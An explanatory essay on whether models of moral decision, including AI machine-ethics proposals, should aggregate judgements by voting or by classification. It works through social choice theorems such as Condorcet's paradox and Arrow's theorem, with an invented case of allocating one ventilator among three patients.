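# Voting and Classification in Models of Moral Decision

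## Choosing an option and labelling an option

A model of moral decision is a procedure, usually written as mathematics or software, that returns a verdict on the options open to a decision maker. Its inputs are the options, the considerations for and against each one, and often the judgements of many people. Algorithms already make decisions of this kind. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of kidney exchanges, in which a patient whose willing donor is a bad match swaps donors with another patient in the same position, and an algorithm determines who receives which kidney.

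A model can reach its verdict by voting, which compares the options and picks one, or by classification, which takes the options one at a time and labels each right or wrong. The theory of voting is called social choice theory. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow turned it into a general mathematical subject in the twentieth century. Classification comes from statistics and machine learning, where a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones.

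Choosing an option and labelling each option lead to the same advice when one option is decent and the other is plainly bad. The advice differs when every option is bad, when several are fine, or when the verdict on an option depends on what else was available.

### Options, reasons, ballots and labels

An *option* is one of the actions or outcomes open to the decision maker, and the *menu* is the set of options available in one decision. The way the modeller describes the options matters. Conitzer and colleagues give the case of a runaway train that will kill one person unless somebody diverts it onto another track, where it will kill a different person. In a game tree, which has a branch for each action and the result at its end, the two options have the same structure, so a model that uses only the tree cannot distinguish them. Yet many philosophers, and many other people, think that diverting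 the train is wrong. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as the passive one.

A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an option without settling the matter on its own. Philosophers call such a reason "pro tanto". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a reason that favours an act makes it right to that extent, but there may still be a reason against it. For example, the fact that a joke is funny may be a reason to tell it, even if there is also a reason to keep quiet because the joke would humiliate someone at the table.

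A *reason-based model* derives its verdict from reasons, so a user can trace the verdict back to them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, formalize this idea using a specification of which properties of the options matter in each context and a relation that fixes which sets of properties outweigh which others. They argue that verdicts alone are not enough, because two moral theories can permit exactly the same acts and disagree about why. A ranking alone has a similar defect, since saying that x is permissible and y is not "because x is better" leaves open what makes x better.

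On the voting side, a *ballot* is one voter's ranking of the options, or the set of options the voter approves. A *profile* is the full collection of ballots in one decision, and a *voting rule* is a function from profiles to the winning option or options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters and four candidates, who can go by the names W, X, Y and Z:

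| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 5 | W, Y, X, Z |
| 7 | X, Z, Y, W |
| 6 | Y, X, Z, W |

Plurality rule counts first places. It elects W, with 8 against 7 for X and 6 for Y, although the other 13 voters all put W last. *Pairwise majority* compares two options by how many ballots rank one above the other. Y beats W by 13 to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7, which makes Y the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option by pairwise majority. (Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because the majorities form a cycle.) The *Borda count* gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot, and it elects X, with 44 points to Y's 38. Three reasonable-looking rules therefore elect three different candidates from the same ballots, so "put it to a vote" does not fully specify a procedure. Theorists still argue over whether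 Y or X has the better claim to win.

*Introduction to the theory of voting II* (Pacuit, 2020) defines a voting rule as a function from profiles to non-empty sets of candidates, so ties can produce several winners, but there is always at least one. Quota rules, which elect any candidate who reaches a fixed share of the vote, don't meet this definition because they sometimes elect nobody, and to that extent they behave like classifiers.

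A *classifier* is a function that gives each option a label, such as permissible or impermissible. Typically it computes a score s(x) for each option x and labels the option permissible if s(x) is at least a *threshold* t, and impermissible otherwise. Groups can also classify options. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), each person i has a utility function uᵢ and a personal threshold τᵢ, and approves option c when uᵢ(c) ≥ τᵢ. The simplest of the paper's collective rules accepts every option that at least a share α of the people approve. Dong and colleagues leave the choice of α to the application, and mention 90 per cent and 40 per cent as values that might suit different settings.

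### Both forms in one proposal

Conitzer and colleagues wanted a general way to build moral judgement into AI systems, instead of ad hoc rules for each domain, and their paper includes both kinds of verdict, choosing an option and labelling one.

To build a moral classifier, researchers describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features. For a self-driving car, these might be the expected number of deaths and who was at fault; for allocating a kidney, they might be the chance that the patient's body rejects it and how urgently the patient needs it. People judge the dilemmas, and a standard learning algorithm uses their judgements as training labels to look for a pattern that applies to new cases. The classifier could output a yes or no, an estimate of how wrong an action is, or an estimate of how probable it is that the action is wrong. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018),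 a survey, presents such classification as the key approach in machine-learning work on ethical decisions.

Conitzer and colleagues mention voting in a parenthesis, while acknowledging that people disagree about moral questions such as whether lying to protect a family member is wrong or required. They suggest that a system could adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or let models of several people's values vote over the alternatives. They name no voting rule and run no experiment. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which cites their paper, took up the idea. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes the resulting system as a model of aggregated moral preferences, built from answers to the online Moral Machine survey and meant to guide autonomous vehicles.

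In their classifier proposal, Conitzer and colleagues first describe the training labels as judgements of the correct decision or decisions in a dilemma, but a few paragraphs later they describe the classifier as sorting a given action into right or wrong. Someone who picks the correct decision has compared all the options, but they may label an action wrong without considering any others. A model trained on one kind of judgement therefore does not necessarily predict the other.

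Conitzer and colleagues also expect aggregation to improve on individual judgement, since mistakes peculiar to one person should cancel out across many. Condorcet proved a version of this in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. If votes are independent and every voter has the same probability p of being right, where p is above one half but below 1, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters and p = 0.7, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. But the theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as guilty or innocent, so it supports a majority *label* more directly than a vote among several options. It also requires the votes to be independent, which they may well not be among people who grew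 up with the same moral teaching.

### From a winner to a label, and back

We can infer that the winner of a vote is permissible only if the best available option is always good enough. A voting rule will return a winner even when all three options on the menu are atrocities. Dietrich and List allow for such cases with their *rightness function*, which assigns to each context the set of permissible options. This set may contain the whole menu, a single option, or nothing at all, in which case the agent faces a moral dilemma.

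Losing the vote makes an option impermissible only if we also assume that an option is permissible exactly when no available option ranks above it. Classical utilitarians accept this assumption, but many people do not. Dietrich and List discuss satisficing utilitarianism, on which an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% as much total welfare as every alternative. If three acts produce totals of 100, 85 and 60, the first two are permissible, but only the first would win. Anyone who believes in acts beyond the call of duty must also reject the assumption, since they rank the heroic option above the ordinary one but consider both permissible.

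Labelling options as permissible or impermissible determines a choice only when exactly one option is permissible. A strict ranking of m options is consistent with m + 1 labellings, because the threshold for permissibility can fall above all the options, below all of them, or between any two neighbours. If a classifier labels k of the m options permissible, k!(m − k)! strict rankings place every permissible option above every impermissible one. For example, if three of five options are permissible, there are 12 such rankings and three possible winners.

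With numerical scores, the highest score gives a choice, and a threshold on the same scores gives labels. A ranking of the options doesn't provide that threshold, since two people can rank the options identically while one approves of them all and the other of none.

Sometimes no ranking fits the labels. Dietrich and List take an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is removed, the guest may no longer take the medium one, because it is now the biggest. If permissible means highest-ranked, the medium and small pieces must tie to fit the first menu, but the small piece must rank strictly higher to fit the second. This is an example of *menu dependence*, where the verdict on an option changes when other options are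 added or removed.

The collective threshold rule of Dong and colleagues applies to each option independently of the others, so it could reproduce the guest's manners only if people changed their approvals from one menu to the next. They prove that threshold rules are the only rules with this independence that also treat voters alike, treat options alike when every voter values them equally, and never drop an option because one more voter approves it.

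Because the majority threshold judges each option independently, it can accept a worse option alongside a better one, as it did in tests by Dong and colleagues. In one dataset, people ranked four AI-generated responses to each of 319 ethical prompts and could flag responses as unacceptable. For 175 prompts, at least one response had unanimous approval, but in at least 132 of these cases the threshold also accepted a response that somebody disapproved of. Dong and colleagues count this as a fault, on the principle that a decisively better option should block a worse one. That principle seems right if the aim is to choose a response. It is less obviously right if the aim is to say which responses are acceptable, because an acceptable response remains acceptable when a better one is available. Their framework leaves the final choice among accepted options to a later step.

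### Persons, theories and reasons as voters

The word "voter" has three meanings in this literature. The most familiar is a person. One dataset that Dong and colleagues use comes from a survey in which 301 people gave weights to eight features of possible kidney recipients, and the researchers turned each person's weights into approvals of particular recipients.

Voting can also model how one person decides when unsure which moral theory is true. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament whose delegates represent moral theories in proportion to the person's credence in each, so that a theory held with 60 per cent confidence gets 60 of 100 seats. On their approach, the right choice is whatever this parliament would decide. *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers credences that shift with the setting of the decision, and identifies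 a class of methods that then violate the very modest requirement that if every theory ranks one act above another, the combined verdict must also rank it higher.

The third kind of voter is a reason within a single judgement. The modeller ranks the options by how strongly the reason favours each, and treats the ranking as a ballot. The idea is older than machine ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice notes that Arrow's framework also applies to one decision maker with several criteria, and cites such applications from 1954 and 1985.

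The mathematics can be the same in all three cases, but an argument for using a rule in one case may not hold in another. Persons get equal votes as a matter of fairness, but nobody owes fairness to a theory or a reason, and a theory with little credence or a weak reason should presumably count for less. Persons can also misreport their views to get a better result. When the voters are reasons, only the modeller who writes their ballots might have that motive. One kind of voter can also contain another, since each respondent in the kidney survey is one of 301 voters and also a small model that weighs eight reasons.

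### One ventilator and three patients

A small invented case is enough to compare the methods. A hospital has one ventilator available, and patients A, B and C all need it. The doctors score each patient from 0 to 10 on three reasons: urgency, expected benefit from the ventilator, and time already waited. A higher score means a stronger reason to give that patient the ventilator.

| Reason | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
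|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Benefit | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Waiting time | 5 | 4 | 8 |

There are three options, one for each patient who could get the ventilator, and leaving it idle is not an option. Each patient scores highest on exactly one of the three reasons. A vote has to determine which patient should get the ventilator, while a classifier has to determine, for each patient separately, whether giving it to that patient would be permissible. The table has everything needed for a vote among the three reasons except the voting rule and any weights for the reasons, but it lacks the threshold a classifier would need.

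## Treating reasons as voters

To hold a vote among the three reasons, the hospital makes a ballot from each row of the ventilator table by ranking the patients from highest score to lowest. The ballots are A, B, C for urgency; B, C, A for benefit; and C, A, B for waiting time. These three rankings make up the profile.

Suppose patient C moves to another hospital, so that only A and B still need the ventilator. A ranks above B on urgency (9 to 8) and waiting time (5 to 4), while B ranks above A on benefit (9 to 4). With one vote for each reason, pairwise majority gives the ventilator to A by 2 to 1. The doctors can explain that A's need is more urgent and that A has waited longer, and they can also acknowledge that B would benefit more. The ballots don't show that A won on urgency and waiting time by one point each, while B won on benefit by five.

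### From marriage partners to moral values

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, Kenneth May (1954) applied the mathematics of Arrow's book on social choice to a single person who judges options by several criteria. He argued that utility theory often fails to describe people's preferences even approximately. A utility function requires transitive preferences, which means that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z must also prefer x to z. May expected people who use several criteria to violate this requirement.

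*Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May tested the idea. He told 62 college students about three hypothetical marriage partners. From best to worst, the order was x, y, z for intelligence, y, z, x for beauty and z, x, y for wealth. The students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and had to choose one from each pair. Seventeen of them chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May thought they chose whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria, which is pairwise majority voting with the criteria as voters.

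The three patients have the same profile as the three partners. When C is an option, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so the hospital can't decide by pairwise majority alone.

Some researchers disputed May's explanation. The sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare 13 crimes by seriousness, two at a time, and repeated the test two months later. According to Moscati, more than 90 per cent of the cycles in the first run did not recur in the second, and the rest involved crimes that the students had rated as nearly equal. Rose concluded that the cycles came from carelessness or from forced choices between crimes that people found equally serious. Other critics pointed out that May had not let his students say they were indifferent.

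Random answers could explain the number of cycles May found, but not their direction. Tossing a coin for each of the three pairs produces a cycle one time in four, and 17 of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, had one. But coin-tossing would produce the opposite cycle (y over x, z over y and x over z) just as often, so the chance that 17 random cycles would all run in the direction May predicted is about 1 in 131,000. Some of the students probably did count criteria. Most did not, or at least not with equal votes, since giving each of the three criteria one vote produces a cycle and 45 students had none.

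Susan Hurley brought the analogy into moral philosophy in *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) and then in her book *Natural Reasons* (1989). In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood cites the book as the pioneering discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, Hurley considered whether Arrow's impossibility theorem applies when the criteria are moral values that a person is weighing. The theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Hurley argued that it does not apply to moral values, because one of Arrow's conditions requires the method to work for every logically possible combination of rankings. That requirement makes sense for persons, who can rank the same options in any order and can change their minds. But a moral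 value can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method for weighing values doesn't need to handle all the other rankings.

Hurley's point seems right for a single decision. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants a reusable rule, because the patient in most urgent need may have the most to gain from the ventilator one week and the least the next. A rule based only on the ballots could eventually have to handle every possible profile, even though each value's ranking of the same patients never changed.

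Researchers have used the same framework outside ethics. Some AI programs have default rules, which they follow unless they have information to the contrary. *On Universal Theories of Defaults* (Doyle 1988) treats these rules as preferences among sets of conclusions, and conflicts between the rules as inconsistent preferences. In 2011 the philosopher Samir Okasha treated the criteria for choosing between scientific theories, such as simplicity and fit to data, as voters, and argued that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of that choice. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Morreau 2015) replies, on grounds close to Hurley's, that Okasha's argument fails for important cases, including the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy.

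### The argument for voting

The case for using a vote in a reason-based model has five premises:

1. Reasons compare options. A reason counts in favour of one option over another.
2. Reasons conflict.
3. No reason settles the matter alone.
4. An outvoted reason still counts.
5. A user should be able to trace the verdict to the reasons behind it.

Voting suits a model built on reasons because it combines conflicting comparisons without letting any one of them decide the outcome alone. It also counts the losing ballots along with the winning ones and leaves a record of what each comparison favoured.

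Wedgwood defends in detail the claim that reasons are comparative. He starts from Joseph Raz's view that a reason for an action is a fact that makes the action good in some respect, and adds John Broome's view that being good is just being better than some standard. For actions, the standard is usually the alternatives, so a reason for an action is a fact that makes it better than them in some respect. When an option is better than one alternative and worse than another, Wedgwood thinks the conversational context determines whether we call the fact a reason for the option or against it. He thinks this choice of words is unimportant because ethical theory needs only the underlying comparison. A ballot records how the options rank in that comparison.

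A puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, supports the comparative view. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. If your only options were to save the child or watch, watching would be permissible because of the burns. So avoiding the burns seems to matter at least as much as saving the child's life, which matters far more than keeping the promise. Yet it is wrong to stand and watch when you could keep your promise. The puzzle is how the promise can defeat the much stronger reason to avoid the burns.

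Treating each reason as a ballot explains this easily. Watching and going to the café tie for first on avoiding burns, because you escape the fire either way. They also tie on saving the child's life, since both leave the child in the building. Only the promise distinguishes them, so the café wins 1 to 0. The method does badly on a simpler case, in which you could save the child without being burned but would have to break the promise. There is one reason on each side, so the vote is a tie, although almost everyone would say you must save the child.

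Ballots also omit whether a reason counts against every option. If every option involves torture to the same degree, a ballot based on torture ranks them equally, just as it would if none of them did. Wedgwood accepts that where the options don't differ in any relevant way, there is no reason for or against any of them. This does no harm when we are choosing, because a reason that applies equally to every option can't help us choose, but we need to know about the torture to label the options as right or wrong.

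Reasons conflict in most moral theories, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Kant's categorical imperative and standard rule consequentialism as possible exceptions. Even a theory with only one value can have conflicts. For example, a utilitarian who can bring only one guest to a party has to weigh Joe's pleasure against Jack's.

Whether reasons conflict also depends on how the modeller describes the options. A reason to drink something and a reason to drink water don't conflict, since drinking water satisfies both. In a well-known example, Professor Procrastinate is the right person to review a book and has promised to do so, but if he accepts the invitation he will never write the review. If the options are "accept" and "decline", the reasons favour declining. If "accept" is split into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", they favour accepting and writing.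 One answer in the literature is to describe each option in enough detail that further detail would make no moral difference.

Even the right to life doesn't seem to settle every case by itself. It seems wrong to kill one innocent person to save two strangers, but permissible to do it to save a billion. Cases are more difficult when one consideration determines which other reasons may count. Wedgwood suggests that someone on a committee awarding government contracts should perhaps give family loyalty no weight, even as a tiebreaker. Raz has argued that there are exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. For example, if you promise your partner that you will spend your bonus on whatever is best for your daughter, your own enjoyment is still a reason to buy an espresso machine, but you may no longer act on it. These considerations are like rules about who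 may vote. The voting rule can't supply them, so the modeller has to apply them before the count.

John McDowell would deny, in at least some cases, that an outvoted reason still counts. He thinks that if eating a third donut would be gluttonous, a virtuous person has no reason to eat it, however delicious it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is odd, because the reasons against the donut might win only narrowly, yet the reasons for eating it would then disappear. The objection seems persuasive, but a voting model shows the losing reasons only if it reports the tally. Pairwise majority returns A whether the vote was 2 to 1 or 3 to 0. A hospital that sees the 2 to 1 tally knows that it still has a reason to look for a second ventilator for B.

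How easily a user can trace the verdict depends on the rule. Pairwise majority gives a short explanation, such as that A beat B on urgency and waiting time. With the Borda count, whether A finishes above B can depend on where the ballots place C, so the explanation has to include a third patient. A modeller who is free to invent reasons after seeing the verdict can construct an apparent explanation for anything, because McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that simple majority decision can generate any pattern of preferences, given suitable voters. May avoided this problem by fixing his three criteria in advance, and a modeller should do the same.

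Most of these premises support other methods as much as they support voting. A weighted sum of scores also allows reasons to conflict, lets no single reason decide the result, includes the losing reasons and lets a user trace the result, and so does a classifier that adds up the reasons for and against an option. Only the premise that reasons compare options favours voting over classification, and it supports comparing scores just as much. To justify ballots, we need a further claim, such as that the doctors can agree on who is more urgent but not on how much more urgent.

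### Counting the same reason twice

Reasons, unlike voters in an election, have no register. Wedgwood discusses a puzzle about Ronnie, who loves to dance and has been invited to a party where there will be dancing. Both "Ronnie loves to dance" and "there will be dancing" sound like reasons for him to go. Suppose he also has work to finish. If each of these facts gets one vote, going to the party wins by 2 to 1, even though Ronnie has only one thing to gain from it.

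Wedgwood replies that we should aggregate values rather than facts. He defines a value as a way of being good, such as fairness, promise-keeping or self-interest, and he thinks that every reason for an action is grounded in one. Which fact we call the reason depends on what we take for granted. If we already know there will be dancing, we mention that Ronnie loves it, and if we already know he loves dancing, we mention that there will be dancing. Either way the value is Ronnie's pleasure, which should have one vote, so the party and the work tie.

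Values can overlap too. Being admirable seems to count in an action's favour, but an action is admirable because of the skills and virtues it shows. If these are already on the list, adding admirability counts them twice. Wedgwood therefore requires that no value on the list depend on another in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a pair of reasons that require the same precaution: shooting someone would cause pain, and it would cause severe pain. Both are reasons not to shoot, but they overlap, so we can't simply add them.

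This requirement removes duplicates, but it doesn't determine how finely to divide the values. Suppose the hospital choosing between A and B replaces "benefit" with "years of life gained" and "quality of life afterwards", and B does better on both. Neither depends on the other, so both can stay on the list, and A's 2 to 1 victory becomes a 2 to 2 tie. If the hospital then finds a third independent kind of benefit that favours B, B wins, even though no fact about either patient has changed.

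Wedgwood's account leaves this open, because he is deliberately neutral about which values provide reasons. He even allows, for the sake of argument, a separate value for every end that someone might have, which would make the possible list enormous. We can at least count persons, but a modeller who treats values as voters has to defend the list itself, and ought to check whether the same option wins when the list is divided in other reasonable ways.

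### Reasons that interact

Each ballot in an election counts the same whatever the others say, even if the voters influenced one another beforehand. Reasons are less independent. In an example from the philosopher Shyam Nair, heat is a reason not to go for a run and so is rain, but together they are a weaker reason than either alone, because the rain makes the heat more bearable. Suppose your health is the only reason to run. If facts are the voters, heat or rain alone ties with health, while the two together win 2 to 1, so the vote for staying at home is most decisive when running is least unpleasant.

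Wedgwood again replies by looking for the value, which here is how onerous the run would be. He also explains that each fact seems like a strong reason when mentioned alone because we assume normal conditions, in which hot days, for example, are usually dry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a run causes 8 units of discomfort in dry heat, 7 in cool rain and 3 in warm rain, and that hot days have a 10 per cent chance of rain and rainy days a 10 per cent chance of heat. The expected discomfort is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 if we know only that it is hot, 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6 if we know only that it is raining, and 3 if we know both.

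This gives comfort one vote instead of two, which removes the false majority. But on a ballot, staying at home ranks above running in all three cases, whether the difference is 7.5 units or 3. Wedgwood can represent the weaker reason because his values come in degrees, and he also argues that they combine as a weighted sum. A model that keeps only the rankings can use his reply to remove the false majority, but it can't represent the weaker reason.

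Jonathan Dancy and other "holists" think that such interaction is common, and that the same fact can be a strong reason in one situation and a weak reason, or no reason, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of Dancy's examples, which would affect a ballot in different ways:

| What happens to the reason | Example | Change to its ballot |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears | Somebody forced you to make the promise | Remove it |
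| It reverses | The activity that someone enjoys is humiliating people | Turn it upside down |
| It gets stronger | You are the only person who can help | None |
| It gets weaker | The person who needs help is to blame for the problem | None |

Wedgwood argues that his approach can accommodate this kind of context-dependence without claiming that it occurs. The facts of a situation can together determine how well each option does on a value, which values provide reasons at all, and how much weight each value has. A voting model can reproduce the first two effects by writing or removing ballots for each case, but if every value gets one vote, it cannot vary their weights.

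Much therefore has to be settled before the vote. To write the ballot for promise-keeping, the modeller has to know whether anyone was under duress, whether the promise could be kept, whether it was a solemn vow or a casual remark, and how far the other person was relying on it. Wedgwood allows that there may be no simple principle that covers all of this. Dancy goes further and thinks that no finite set of principles could capture how reasons depend on context, although the Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether holism implies this. If Dancy is right, nobody can write a complete program for turning facts into ballots, and people will have to use their own judgment to fill in at least some of them.

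### One mind and many voters

An electorate differs from a person weighing reasons in another way. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe a decision maker called Liza, whose interests and judgements may conflict and who probably hasn't considered every reason she has. She can still hope in principle that her values, taken together, will rationally support her decision. A group whose members disagree has less reason to expect this, since they may not share the same values.

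A person can therefore reconsider which ballots to count after seeing the result, which would be fraud if an election officer did it. If the doctors find it hard to accept that A should have the ventilator, they can ask whether a small difference in waiting time should count at all when B would benefit so much more. They might decide that waiting time matters only between patients who would benefit about equally. They would then remove its ballot, leaving urgency and benefit tied at 1 to 1. Removing it can be a legitimate correction, but only if the doctors are willing to apply the same rule when it favours the other patient.

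## What the theorems on voting rules allow

When only patients A and B needed the ventilator, giving each reason one vote awarded it to A. When patient C needed it too, the majorities formed a cycle. Several theorems explain why a third option makes so much difference, and what the hospital would have to give up under any other voting rule. These theorems were developed mostly with electorates in mind, so a modeller who counts reasons as votes has to check whether their conditions still make sense.

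### Majority rule for two options

Suppose n voters choose between two options. Let vᵢ = 1 if voter i favours the first option and vᵢ = −1 if voter i favours the second. A rule f takes the votes and returns 1 if the first option wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. In 1952, two years before his paper on intransitive preferences, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are:

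- *Universal domain*: f gives a result for every combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: f treats voters alike, so reordering v₁, …, vₙ doesn't change the result.
- *Neutrality*: f treats options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result. In symbols, f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
- *Positive responsiveness*: if f is 0 or 1, and one or more voters switch from −1 to 1 while the rest stay put, the new result is 1.

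The proof is short for three voters. Suppose that under some rule the first option ties or loses when it has two of the three votes. Neutrality and anonymity then imply that it ties or wins when it has only one. Positive responsiveness implies that it wins if it gains a second vote, which contradicts the assumption.

Every other rule therefore breaks at least one of the conditions. Giving some voters extra weight breaks anonymity. A jury that acquits unless two thirds vote to convict breaks neutrality, though the presumption of innocence may justify this. A rule that requires two thirds of the votes for either option to win breaks positive responsiveness, because one more vote may leave a tie in place.

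List and Pettit (2004) note that people often take the theorem to vindicate majoritarian democracy for choices between two alternatives, but that many collective decisions are more complex. The hospital's decision is also more complex.

### The cycle among three patients

The hospital's cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is an example of Condorcet's paradox. Majorities can form a cycle even though every ballot is a consistent ranking.

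Comparing the patients one pair at a time hides the cycle without removing it. The patient the doctors leave until last always gets the ventilator. If they compare A with B and then the winner with C, C gets it. If they start with B and C, A gets it, and if they start with A and C, B does.

The Borda count doesn't pick a winner either. A gets 2 points for urgency, 0 for benefit and 1 for waiting time. B gets 1, 2 and 0, and C gets 0, 1 and 2, so all three tie at 3 points. They also tie under plurality rule, with one first place each.

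No rule that treats the reasons alike and the patients alike can break this tie. If we replace A with B, B with C and C with A on every ballot, the urgency ballot (A, B, C) becomes the old benefit ballot (B, C, A), the benefit ballot becomes the old waiting-time ballot, and the waiting-time ballot becomes the old urgency ballot. The three ballots are the same as before, so a rule that elects A must also elect B and C. The hospital has to draw lots, give the reasons unequal weight or use more information than the rankings contain.

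Such profiles are fairly rare if every combination of rankings is equally likely. Three reasons can rank three patients without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. But reasons don't rank patients at random, so this figure doesn't indicate how often a hospital would face the problem.

### Five ballots and three rules

Voting rules can produce different winners even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose three ballots rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

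| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A has 3 first places, B has 2 and C has 0 | A |
| Pairwise majority | A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2 | A |
| Borda count | B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2 | B |
| Borda count without C | A has 3 points and B has 2 | A |

Three ballots rank A first, B second and C last, and two rank B first, C second and A last. The Borda winner is B, but deleting C makes it A. This menu dependence is hard to defend by pointing to any merit of C, since every ballot ranks C below B. Defenders of the Borda count can reply that the position of C is informative. C falls between B and A on the two ballots that favour B, but below both on the three that favour A, so perhaps the two reasons for B are stronger than the three for A. We can't determine this from the ballots alone, because B might be only slightly better than A even where C falls between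 them.

### Arrow's theorem and why it holds

Kenneth Arrow started from conditions instead of particular rules, and asked which rules could meet them all. In his framework a rule f takes a profile of rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ) and returns one overall ranking R. We write x Rᵢ y when voter i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y when voter i ranks x strictly higher. Without a subscript, R and P refer to the overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives five conditions:

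| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts every possible profile | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for all rankings R₁, …, Rₙ, ties included |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | For all x, y and z: x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If every voter ranks x above y, so does the result | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
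| Non-dictatorship | No voter's strict preferences always prevail | There is no j such that x Pⱼ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of x and y depends only on how the voters order x and y | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* agree on x and y for every i, then R and R* agree on x and y |

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five conditions.

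The hospital's ballots are enough to show why. A group of reasons is decisive if the result must rank one patient above another whenever every reason in the group does. All three reasons together are decisive by weak Pareto. The proof removes reasons from this group, keeping it decisive, until only one remains.

The proof first shows that a reason that prevails once against all the others always prevails. Suppose the result puts A above B although only urgency favours A. By independence, this must happen in every profile where urgency favours A over B and the other two reasons favour B over A. Now take a profile where urgency ranks A, B, C, while the other reasons put B above both A and C, and rank A and C in any order. Unrestricted domain allows this profile. The result puts A above B, and B above C by weak Pareto, so it puts A above C. By independence, the position of B can't affect this,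 so urgency settles the order of A and C whatever the other reasons favour. Similar steps extend this to the remaining pairs, so urgency is a dictator. The same argument works for a group of reasons that prevails once against all the others.

Next, suppose that urgency and benefit are decisive together, and that the ballots are the hospital's actual ones. Both reasons favour B over C, so the result puts B above C. The result must also order A and C. If it puts A above C, it agrees with urgency against both other reasons, so urgency is a dictator. Otherwise C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B is also above A. Only benefit favours B over A, so benefit is a dictator. A similar step shrinks any larger group of reasons that are decisive together, and repeating it leaves a single decisive reason.

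Each familiar rule therefore breaks one of the conditions. Pairwise majority returns a cycle instead of an ordering on the hospital's ballots, and the Borda count breaks independence. A hospital could rank patients by urgency, use benefit only to break ties in urgency, and use waiting time only to break remaining ties. This rule meets every condition except non-dictatorship, and it would give the ventilator to A because of a one-point lead over B on urgency.

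A hospital needs only a winner, not a complete ranking, which may be a reason to drop the ordering condition. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a standard for individual choice to collective choice. His objection is weaker when the voters are reasons, because the result is then supposed to be one person's judgement. Arrow later gave a different defence of the condition, that an ordering makes the choice independent of the path that leads to it, whereas the result of the hospital's pairwise votes depended on the path.

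Charles Plott found that path independence requires less than a full ordering, because strict preference has to be transitive but indifference doesn't. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard showed that weakening the condition this way leaves only oligarchies. An oligarchy is a group of voters who prevail when they all agree, and each of whom can block any strict preference that goes against their own. If all three of the hospital's reasons belong to the oligarchy, every pair of patients ties, since at least one reason favours each patient over each of the others.

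### Strategic voting

Arrow's theorem takes the ballots as given, but voters may misreport their preferences to get a better result. In the five-ballot example, the Borda winner is B. If two of the three voters who favour A swap B and C on their ballots, A wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. If only one of them does, A and B tie. Borda reportedly answered this kind of objection by saying that he had meant his scheme for honest people. Ramon Llull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed similar methods centuries earlier, recommended that voters first take an oath to tell the truth and strip themselves of all sins.

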